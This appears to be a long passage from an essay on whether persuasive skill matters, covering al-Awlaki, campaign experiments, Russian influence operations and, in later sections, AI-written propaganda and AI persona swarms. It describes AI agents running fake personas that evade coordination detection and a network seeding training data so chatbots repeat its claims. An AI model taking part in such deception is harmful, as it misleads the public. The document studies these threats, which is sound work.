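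Investigators have linked dozens of attackers and would-be attackers in the West to Anwar al-Awlaki, though in different ways. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had attended al-Awlaki's mosque in Virginia. Hasan later wrote to him repeatedly and received two short replies. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner that Christmas, had sought al-Awlaki out in Yemen, where al-Qaeda supplied the bomb. In 2010 Roshonara Choudhry, a student in London, stabbed the British politician Stephen Timms, who survived. She told the police she had listened to more than 100 hours of al-Awlaki's lectures online. She had never contacted him, and the police found no group behind her.

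Choudhry is a clear exception to the rule that people join through someone they know, although she acted alone and joined no group. Cases like hers seem to have been uncommon at the time. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Paul Gill and colleagues, 2017) examined 223 people convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom. Those who had used the internet to learn about their cause or their crime were more likely than the rest to have dealt with other extremists in person, so the two routes tended to go together. Jonathan Kenyon and colleagues studied official assessments of convicted extremists in England and Wales and found that the internet played a growing part in more recent cases. Studies of recruits from the 1960s, or even from 2004, may therefore understate what a persuader can now do without local contacts. People can also make close friends online, so a recruit who has met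 nobody in person may still have joined through a friend.

Al-Awlaki's influence did not depend on original ideas. One of his best-known lecture series on jihad was an English version of an Arabic work by Yusuf al-Uyayri, a Saudi al-Qaeda leader. Al-Awlaki made its arguments available to people who could not read Arabic, using stories and plain, colloquial English at a time when few jihadist preachers could do so.

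His admirers then did most of the distribution, copying his recordings and posting them for free. In 2017, as Scott Shane reported in *The New York Times*, a search for his name on YouTube returned more than 70,000 videos, some of them news reports or criticism. After the company began removing his work, the number fell to 18,600. He had been dead for six years and could no longer adapt his words to anyone, but new attackers were still citing him.

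Al-Awlaki's skill as a speaker still mattered, because it gave people a reason to copy his recordings. Adam Gadahn was also born in the United States, spoke English as his first language and appeared in videos that al-Qaeda's media arm distributed around the world, but he never attracted a comparable following. So English and a distribution network were not enough. Al-Awlaki was a much better speaker. Unlike Gadahn, he had also spent years building an audience with lectures that had nothing to do with violence, and many of his listeners trusted him before he asked them to support it. This one comparison can't show how much of his following came from his talent and how much from that trust, which his talent had helped him earn.

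Each exposure to al-Awlaki's recordings had a tiny effect. If 100 of a million listeners turned to violence because of them, that would be one in 10,000. Some of those 100 would already have been looking for a justification and might have found it in another preacher. Al-Awlaki needed to record each lecture only once, but he could not have reached so many listeners without the people who copied and circulated his work.

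## What campaign experiments show about message quality and skill

A campaign can measure a message's effect by showing it to some randomly chosen voters and not to others. Because chance decides who sees it, neither the persuader's fame nor the size of the audience can explain a difference between the two groups' responses. Testing several messages this way also shows how much better a good one is than an ordinary one, which nobody can learn from the career of a single preacher such as al-Awlaki.

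### One more contact before an election

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, on whether mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements from American campaigns changed which candidate people would vote for. They concluded that the average effect of such contact in general elections is zero. From the 40 earlier studies, their best guess was that contact in the last two months before an election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate they thought defensible was one in 175.

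Poor campaigning doesn't seem to explain this. Kalla and Broockman ran their nine experiments with one organisation, Working America, whose staff wrote all the scripts. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, Working America's canvassers raised support for its endorsed candidate by about 11 percentage points. In North Carolina in 2016, they raised turnout by nearly two points, more than canvassers usually manage. But when they tried to change votes in the last two months before the 2016 general election, their average effect across the experiments was almost exactly zero.

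The same organisation was therefore very persuasive in one election and not at all in another. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters in a general election can rely on party labels, and by the last weeks have already heard from the news whatever else they care to know. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help voters choose.

Timing also mattered. In three campaigns, Kalla and Broockman could compare early contact with late contact:

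| Campaign | Effect of early contact, measured at once | Effect of early contact, measured later | Effect of late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 points | −0.7 points | +1.6 points |
| Television, governor of Texas | +5.4 points | −0.2 points | +1.2 points |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | +5.9 points | −0.2 points | −0.8 points |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The effect of the television advertisements disappeared within a week, so a campaign that measured only the immediate response would have overestimated how well its message worked.

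### How much messages differ

Skill in choosing a message can matter even when the average effect is near zero, because its value depends on how much the messages differ in effect. If ten messages each win one vote in 100, choosing carefully among them gains nothing. If nine win no votes and the tenth wins ten in 100, the average is the same, but someone who can recognise the tenth message can expect to win ten times as many votes as someone who picks at random.

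Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for this spread in the 2016 presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks they tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people, and showed a comparison group an advertisement for car insurance. The average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate 0.05 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

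The standard deviation of the effects across the experiments was 0.07 scale points for opinion of the candidate and 2 percentage points for the vote. But most of the groups contained only a few hundred people, and the results varied no more than they would have by chance if every advertisement had been equally effective. Attacks worked about as well as positive advertisements, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

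Coppock and colleagues point out that a few of these results would have been misleading by themselves. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on opinion of the candidate, readers would have seen one large success and three failures. They might well have credited the success to an inspired message, though chance could have produced all four results.

It takes much more data to separate real differences from chance. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 video advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on about 500,000 people through Swayable, a company they hired to run the tests online. The researchers had access to every relevant experiment, so campaigns couldn't hide their failures. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, which matters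 because the study concludes that testing is valuable.

| Elections | Average effect on the vote | Standard deviation of the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Below the presidency, 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Below the presidency, 2020 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Presidential, 2020 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The 2018 standard deviation is the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. These standard deviations exclude variation from sampling error. They average 51% of the mean effect across elections and measures. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one advertisement in six is at least 51% better than average, and about one in 40 is at least twice as good.

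Choosing a better advertisement is worthwhile if it can double a campaign's effect, but audience sizes vary by far more than a factor of two. Assuming the same bell curve, an average advertisement with three times the audience would probably change more votes than the best of the 617. This comparison covers only advertisements that campaigns thought worth testing, so it measures how much professional work varies and leaves open how much worse an amateur would do.

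### Predicting which messages will work

Political consultants charge for their judgement about what will persuade voters. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested that judgement in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They measured the effects of 172 written messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked more than 1,500 people who work in politics, as well as members of the public, to predict those effects.

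Political professionals and laypeople both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. Laypeople greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the professionals were not meaningfully more accurate. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue improved the professionals' predictions. In AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, Kalla concludes that practitioners "have fairly poor intuitions about which messages people will find persuasive".

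Someone who guesses will pick the better of two messages half the time. Even a perfect judge would score less than 100%, because sampling error sometimes puts the worse message ahead in a survey. This happens more often when the true effects are close together. The professionals may therefore have done poorly partly because the messages differed so little in their effects.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* reports forecasts by 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople of how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but every group overestimated the messages' effects. The experts' advantage may have come partly from expecting smaller effects, rather than from knowing which message would work best.

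Hewitt and colleagues looked for general rules that could replace personal judgement. Research assistants recorded about 30 features of the advertisements, such as their tone, who spoke in them, whether they gave new facts and how expensive they looked. Only "pushiness" had a consistent and statistically significant relationship with success in more than one type of election. Pushy advertisements improved opinion of the candidate more than others did in both sets of 2020 races, but had no consistent effect on the vote.

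Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on the vote, depending on the election. The top figure is large enough to be useful, though Hewitt and colleagues don't treat it that way. But features associated with success in 2018 were often not associated with it in 2020, so a consultant could easily have misapplied the lessons of 2018 in 2020.

*Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* bases the finding in its title on readers' ratings of how persuasive the arguments seemed. Both professionals and the public are bad at predicting actual persuasion, so such ratings are weak evidence that these groups changed more minds.

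### Testing several and airing the best

If nobody can tell which advertisement will work, a campaign can make several and test them. Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much this would help a typical US Senate campaign. They used an earlier estimate that television advertising costs $200 per vote gained, and assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make and $2.50 per person to test. They then ran a simulation to find how many advertisements a campaign should make, and how many people it should test them on, to win the most votes.

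| Media budget | Votes gained without testing | Votes gained with testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 6,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 40,197 | 61% |

The larger gain comes from choosing the best of many advertisements. Suppose the campaign with $5 million spends $300,000 making 20 advertisements and $250,000 testing them on 5,000 people each. The remaining $4.45 million would win 22,250 votes with an average advertisement. The best of 20 random draws from a bell curve is typically 1.87 standard deviations above the average. One standard deviation is 51% of the average advertisement's effect, so the best advertisement should be 1 + 0.51 × 1.87 = 1.95 times as effective as the average one. If the test always identified it, the campaign would win about 43,400 votes. The simulation gives a lower figure because it allows for tests that pick the wrong advertisement.

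The campaign with $1 million would spend nearly a third of its budget making 20 advertisements, so it can't test as many as a richer campaign can. Hewitt and colleagues therefore argue that testing makes money more important in elections, since rich campaigns can both find a better advertisement and show it to more people.

In the simulation, at the spread Hewitt and colleagues estimated, a campaign does best by spending about 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing advertisements. An adviser who could pick the best advertisement by instinct would save the campaign at most that much. A well-funded campaign can get most of such an adviser's value through trial and error.

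Testing many advertisements can't replace someone who writes far better ones than anyone else. On the same bell curve, only about one advertisement in two million would be at least 3.5 times as effective as average, and no campaign could make enough at random to find it. The experiments found no sign of such an advertisement, but they can't rule one out because they tested only what today's professionals produce.

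Testing can also help a campaign choose its audience. In North Carolina, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor for supporting a law that restricted which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The flyers appeared to work well with Black voters but to turn white voters against the Democratic candidate. Working America had not foreseen this, and it removed many white voters from its lists. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state, targeting based on experiments won 5.6 more votes for president per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. But the follow-up studies were not randomised, and Kalla and Broockman accept that their positive results may be flukes.

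An experiment in Oregon in 2008 is better evidence that insight matters. A group that supported abortion rights realised that many like-minded voters did not know that their Republican senator was not consistently on their side. It identified such voters with a survey and sent them a leaflet, which moved the vote against him by an estimated 3.9 points. The group had to notice the misunderstanding before it could exploit it, but it also needed the survey to find the right people, and most voters don't answer surveys.

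The estimated value of testing depends on whether the advertisement that is most persuasive in a survey would also be most persuasive on television. People in a survey watch the whole advertisement and answer questions immediately, while viewers at home can ignore it and may not vote for weeks. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the average effect is about 100 times smaller outside the survey. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found only a small effect on the vote when they randomised which areas received digital advertisements that drew more than a million views. The simulation assumes that every advertisement's effect shrinks in the same proportion, so testing is worth less than estimated if viewers forget the most persuasive advertisements fastest.

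A campaign also loses much of the advantage it gains from testing if its opponent tests too. Swayable tested advertisements in 20% of the closest House races in 2018 and 56% in 2022. Its *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* claims that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. Once both sides pick their best advertisement, which side persuades more voters may again depend mostly on how much airtime each can buy.

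### Long conversations at the door

The strongest evidence that a better method of persuasion can matter comes from conversations rather than advertisements. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla studied 56 canvassers who had conversations of around ten minutes with Miami voters about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences. A comparison group talked about recycling instead.

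The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months, whereas an advertisement's effect can disappear within a week. The reduction was larger than the average fall in Americans' hostility to gay people between 1998 and 2012. The conversations also increased support for an anti-discrimination law, even after voters had heard arguments against the law.

Kalla and Broockman tested the method further in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020). In the first of three experiments, canvassers who used only arguments had no effect on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted at least four months. In the other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

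Here, how canvassers talked to people determined whether they had a lasting effect or none. The activists who developed the method needed insight into how people respond to criticism, and years of practice. But canvassers didn't have to rediscover it, because organisations could train them to use it.

The difficulty is reaching enough people. In the 2020 study, 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters, or about 30 each. If a yes-or-no question divides people evenly, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is 4 percentage points, so a canvasser who had 30 conversations would change about one person's answer. Changing 15,000 answers, roughly the number of votes that the $5 million campaign gains by testing, would take 375,000 conversations, or 12,500 canvassers having 30 each.

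The comparison is rough, because changing an attitude is not the same as winning a vote, a canvasser could have many more than 30 conversations in a year, and a lasting change may be worth more than a brief one. But the method still takes someone's time for every person it reaches, which is why people are interested in whether AI systems could hold such conversations. Among human persuaders, an organisation with thousands of trained volunteers could achieve more with this method than a brilliant canvasser working alone.

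### Opposing messages and short exposures

Kalla and Broockman show that opponents' replies can't fully explain why persuasion had no measurable effect in these election experiments. Nearly all the experiments took place while both sides were campaigning, but an opposing campaign didn't know which voters were in the treatment group, so it couldn't reply to them and leave the comparison group alone.

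Competition can still weaken a message, because a voter who has already heard both sides for months has less to learn from a canvasser than one who has heard nothing. Most of the primaries that Kalla and Broockman examined were also competitive, and campaigns did persuade people there, so competition seems to matter most when voters can rely on a party label. None of these campaigns controlled information to the extent that the Nazis did after they took over German radio. A propagandist without rivals, skilled or not, might achieve much more than the experiments suggest.

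Like the study of Hitler's speeches, the experiments measure the effect of one more contact, not of a whole campaign. A hundred contacts could together decide a close election even if each one's effect is too small to detect.

Most of the contacts were short, too. Broockman and Kalla studied longer exposure by paying regular viewers of Fox News to watch CNN, a rival channel, for a month in 2020. Some of the viewers' factual beliefs and political opinions changed, but most of the changes faded after the payments stopped and the viewers returned to their old habits. CNN did not tailor its programmes to them. A persuader who talked to the same person for months could learn which arguments worked and adjust. Skill might matter more in that setting than in a thirty-second advertisement or a single visit.

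## Online influence operations and their audiences

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to change the opinions or behaviour of a target public, so its organisers have to find an audience while hiding who is behind the message. A political campaign can buy airtime for its best advertisement, and voters usually know which side the campaign is on.

*The Breakout Scale (Nimmo, 2020)* explains how online influence operations reach new audiences. Operators create accounts under false names and give them a message to post. They first place the message at an "insertion point", which may be a Facebook group, a hashtag or one journalist's inbox. If real people there repeat it to a community the operation had not reached, the message has had a "breakout". Each breakout may bring a larger or more influential audience.

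In 2016, Russian military intelligence stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party, and invented a hacker to publish them. The fake hacker gained followers and offered material to reporters. WikiLeaks, a website with a much larger audience, then asked to host future leaks, saying "it will have a much higher impact than what you are doing". The committee's chairwoman resigned after the emails came out. The operators needed skill to steal the emails and get them published, but they didn't have to write anything persuasive, because the emails were genuine.

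### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who was investigating influence operations for the analytics company Graphika, devised a scale that ranks them by how far their messages spread.

| Category | How far the message spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and died out within a couple of hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network, ran hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
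| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | The *Los Angeles Times* included tweets from two fake Russian accounts in a 2017 article |
| Five | Celebrities and politicians | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The theft and release of the Democrats' emails |

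The scale does not measure the quality of the message, so a crude lie that a film star repeats ranks above a brilliant essay that nobody shares. An operation's ranking can also fall. The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation closely linked to the Russian government, reached Category Six in 2016, but by late 2019 its latest campaign was confined almost entirely to Instagram.

An operation can rank high on Nimmo's scale without changing anything. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston and invited one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still puts this in Category Six, because investigators who had found the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent.

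Nimmo accepts that the scale measures potential impact. He doubts that outsiders can measure changes in opinion while an operation is under way, since they don't know what its organisers want and many other things also affect opinion. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) takes the stricter view that influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done otherwise. On that view, the scale describes a step towards influence.

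*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that aim to go viral but has limits for others. In one of Nimmo's own examples, Iranian operators posed as journalists and approached chosen individuals for interviews. They could have got everything they wanted from those people and still ranked near the bottom of the scale.

### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

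Estimates of the audience for the Internet Research Agency's campaign are very large, but they include anyone who could have seen even one post. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's posts over about two years. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the posts could also have reached 32 million American Twitter users in the eight months before the 2016 election.

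To find out who got more than that, Eady and colleagues used a survey of 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names. They collected 1.2 billion posts from every account these people followed and looked for posts from accounts Twitter had identified as the agency's. They couldn't tell which posts people read, so their figures measure reach more than exposure.

One per cent of the respondents received 70% of the Russian posts that appeared in people's feeds, and 10% received 98%. Other political content was less concentrated, with the top 1% receiving 24% of posts from the national news media and 37% of posts from politicians. One per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian material, much as a small minority of Islamic State's supporters did most of its work on Twitter.

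In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from the national news media. But if the Russian posts were as concentrated in that month as over the whole period, the top 1% of respondents had about 280 a day in their feeds, while the bottom 90% had about one every eleven days.

People who called themselves strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Most were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, the candidate the agency is thought to have favoured. Few had chosen to follow a Russian account. By election day, 75% to 80% of the posts reached them because an ordinary user they followed had shared them. The agency's posts therefore did spread beyond its own followers, but mostly to people who already agreed with it.

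Eady and colleagues also compared respondents' opinions in April 2016 with their opinions just before the election and the votes they later reported. People who received more Russian posts did not move towards Trump's positions on eight policy issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. The best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

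Even the top of that interval would mean a small effect on the election. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so a rise of 0.78 points among its users would be about 0.16 points among all voters. If all those votes had come from Hillary Clinton, they would have changed the gap between the candidates by about a third of a point. Clinton's easiest path to victory required winning Wisconsin, which she lost by 0.77 points. The calculation assumes that the effect was the same everywhere and that people who received many Russian posts did not otherwise differ from people who received few.

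### What the studies could have missed

That last assumption is doubtful, because nobody assigned the posts at random. Comparing each person's views with their earlier views doesn't account for other things that changed during the campaign. If heavy users of political Twitter were growing tired of Trump for some other reason, the Russian posts could have won him votes that the comparison would not show.

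*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) had the same problem and much less data. The researchers surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October and again in November 2017. They identified who first interacted with one of the agency's accounts between the surveys, for instance by liking one of its tweets or following someone who mentioned it. They found no detectable change in any of six measures, including feelings about the other party, political opinions and the range of political accounts people followed.

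The main comparison in Bail and colleagues' study had only 44 people in one group and 1,106 in the other. By the usual rule of thumb, a comparison of that size reliably detects only effects larger than about 0.4 standard deviations. The best doorstep conversations in Kalla and Broockman's 2020 experiments had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations. The study's main result therefore rules out a large change in the people who interacted with Russian accounts, but not an effect as large as a skilled canvasser's.

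Bail and colleagues partly made up for this with a second test, which used earlier and later surveys of the same people, taken between February 2016 and April 2018. It included 213 people who had interacted with the accounts at least once and 67 who had done so three or more times. They had not become more extreme, but the only measure was where they placed themselves on a five-point scale from left to right, which is blunt.

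They also found that the people most likely to interact with the accounts followed politicians mainly from their own side, were very interested in politics and used Twitter often. In Zaller's terms, these users were likely to receive a political message and unlikely to change their minds because of it. Among users who interacted with the accounts, those interactions made up on average 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

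*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* objects that this kind of selection distorts estimates of the agency's impact. It cites a working paper that found Twitter users changed the frequency and tone of their tweets after the agency's bots contacted them, but that result is also only a correlation.

Neither study covers Facebook, which had about 3.5 times as many American users as Twitter, or the stolen emails, which reached the public largely through the news. Both studies could also miss indirect effects. If a Russian post led a newspaper to run a story, the story could influence readers whether or not they had seen the post. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's greatest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election.

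These results show that an organisation with money, staff and a potential audience of tens of millions can still fail to reach people who might change their minds. They do not settle whether a cleverer agency would have done better. The agency's posts had little chance to persuade anyone outside a small and already partisan group, so their quality was barely tested.

### Propaganda written by AI

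If operations struggle mainly to reach people, better writing should help them only a little. The first good evidence on AI-written propaganda comes from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), but it is already dated, because the experiment was run in December 2021 with GPT-3, a language model from before ChatGPT. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that were probably Russian or Iranian. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing its main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style, and had it write three new versions. They then asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with claims such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

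| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

The original articles had a persuasion rate of 30%, compared with 25% for GPT-3's. A model that is now far out of date could therefore nearly match paid propagandists. Excluding two GPT-3 articles that had missed the point closed about half of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

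The last row is weaker evidence that the machine could do better than the propagandists. Goldstein and colleagues used the same answers to pick the best articles and to measure them, so part of the machine's lead is probably luck. A propagandist would also have to run such a test to know which article was best, since even political professionals are poor at guessing.

All these figures are much higher than those from campaign experiments, where an advertisement might shift support by a point or two. Most people probably knew little about these topics, and it is easier to agree with a claim about Syrian oil than to switch parties.

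*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a study by Spitale and colleagues of tweets written by GPT-3. The 697 participants could not tell these tweets from real users' tweets, and were slightly worse at spotting false claims written by GPT-3 (scoring 0.89) than those written by people (0.92). The difference is statistically significant but would matter little to an operation whose tweets hardly anyone sees.

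### A propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) observed what happened when a real Russian operation adopted AI. The operation ran DC Weekly, a website that claimed to be an American news outlet. The site's journalists were fictitious, and it published a steady flow of ordinary political news, mostly taken from elsewhere. This made it look genuine when it published the operation's made-up stories, such as one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

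Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied its news almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. On 20 September the wording suddenly became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere. The operators had started rewriting articles with AI, and one published that day ended with a note that GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles contained leftover instructions from the operators, such as to favour Republicans or be cynical about NATO. The operators also used AI to score other outlets' articles for importance, presumably to choose which to rewrite.

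Wack and colleagues compared the site's output before and after that date, using its 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. They used the site's busier earlier months as the baseline, because it had published much less in the two months before the change. Other things may also have changed in September, such as the number of staff, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

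The site also seems to have covered a wider range of topics. A measure of how many topics each article mixed rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but because it is an average over single articles, it is only indirect evidence about the site as a whole. The change in its sources is clearer. Once the operators could have articles translated and rewritten with the slant they wanted, they no longer depended on outlets that already shared it, and they began taking stories from Fox News and Russian-language state media.

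Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Professional writers at partisan outlets had written most of the older articles, so matching them was not trivial.

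AI therefore helped this operation produce more articles of about the same quality. Wack and colleagues did not measure whether more people read them, so the study doesn't show that AI increased the operation's influence. The operation's greatest success, the yacht story, depended on people who already had audiences. Members of Congress were among the tens of thousands of social media users who repeated it, which would put it in Category Five on Nimmo's scale. The AI-written news around the story may have helped by making the site look respectable. AI probably also makes a site cheaper to replace. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the operation quickly set up several similar sites.

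### What AI companies have detected

AI companies can observe operations that use their models, because the operators' requests pass through the companies' systems. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which has used his scale in its reports. The table draws on OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) and its June follow-up, Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) and Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025).

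| Operation | Use of AI | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored Discontent", from China (OpenAI, February 2025) | Comments in English and long articles in Spanish criticising the United States | News outlets in Latin America published the articles, some as sponsored content |
| "Helgoland Bite", from Russia, on Germany's 2025 election (OpenAI, June 2025) | Posts in German | A Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers and an X account with about 27,000 followers |
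| A commercial service with clients in several countries (Anthropic, 2025) | Running more than 100 fake personas, including deciding when each should like, share or comment | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no viral posts |
| Groups linked to Iran, China, Russia and others (Google, 2025) | Research, inventing personas, translation and ideas for reaching more people | Not measured |

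Most of this is office work that people could also do, but more slowly. "Sponsored Discontent" may have had the widest audience in the table, and it gained at least part of that audience by paying established outlets. Some of the 27,000 followers of one fake X account may also be fake.

A case OpenAI published in February 2026 shows how much an operation can still depend on people. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but ChatGPT refused. The user later used it to edit progress reports on similar operations, which described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

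The companies report only the operations they detect, which limits what anyone can conclude from the small audiences. Operators can run freely available models on their own computers, where no company sees their requests, and the most skilful operators may be the hardest to catch. A company that shuts an operation down early never learns how large it would have become. But an operation that reached millions of people would be hard to hide from journalists and platforms, even if nobody could tell that AI had written its posts. The reports are therefore fairly good evidence that AI had not yet produced a huge, obvious success, but weaker evidence that it made no difference.

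### Swarms of AI personas

The strongest reason to think AI will change this is that it could fake the audience's reaction as well as produce the message. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

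Schroeder and colleagues argue that the cost and slowness of human labour limited the Internet Research Agency, whereas one person with a swarm of AI agents could run thousands of personas. The agents could map who talks to whom, join communities that seem open to persuasion and spend months there before saying anything political. They could try many versions of a message and spread the ones that get the best response. They would also be harder to detect, because the usual method looks for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and each persona would write differently and post at different times.

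The most feared harm is false consensus. People judge what is normal and true partly by what others seem to think. If fifty members of a forum independently reach the same view, that is some evidence for it, but if one operator controls all fifty accounts, their agreement is no more evidence than a single post. Repetition may also make a message more persuasive. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people become more inclined to believe a claim they have seen several times. Operators used to repeat a message by copying it exactly, which is easy to spot, but AI can reword it every time.

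Cleverness and reach are hard to separate in this argument, because an agent that understood a community well enough to be welcome there would gain its audience through skill. Many such agents could then do the work of an organisation, much as the Nazis' local members did by talking to people they knew.

Investigators have observed parts of this. Anthropic's case is the closest because its model coordinated more than a hundred personas, but people had set up the operation for paying clients, and no post went viral. Schroeder and colleagues also point to deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and to the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites. Few people visit those sites. The network seems intended to get its articles into AI training data so that chatbots will repeat its claims to their users.

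Nobody has shown that a swarm made a community believe in a false consensus and changed its members' opinions or votes. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they describe are conditional, and that much depends on how platforms choose what to show people.

There are reasons to doubt that swarms would have the full effect. An operation can have many personas and still have no audience. Spamouflage Dragon's posts, for example, drew reactions only from its own accounts. Better agents might attract real people, but they would compete for attention with everyone else's posts, including those of other swarms. Rapid testing can show an operator at once which message gets the most likes, but not which one changes votes, so the operator could end up with posts that are very popular among people who already agree. Campaign experiments have also found that a measured change of opinion can vanish within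 a week.

A swarm might still do damage without persuading anyone, for instance by harassing a journalist until she stops writing. Schroeder and colleagues also expect that if people start to suspect that most strangers online are machines, they may retreat to private groups or trust only accounts with verified identities and large followings. Swarms would then have more difficulty reaching people, while celebrities, politicians and established news outlets would gain influence because they already have audiences.

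## Whether more capable AI models persuade better

Experiments with AI models can vary the persuader's ability while keeping the topic and the kind of listener the same, which is hard to do with human persuaders.

Researchers studying AI persuasion usually measure a model's strength by its scale, the amount of computing used in its main training. Scale is not the same as intelligence, but models trained with more computing generally do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

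Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues first tested the effect of model size with single messages, in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). They showed survey participants political messages written by 24 models. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly, and the best models were only slightly ahead of much smaller ones. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherent messages that stayed on topic, and extra size can't help with that once a model does it every time. But a short message also limits how much a writer's cleverness can help, because the writer can't respond to the reader's objections.

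### Nineteen models in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments on conversations with AI, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. In each conversation, one of 19 models tried to persuade the participant of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

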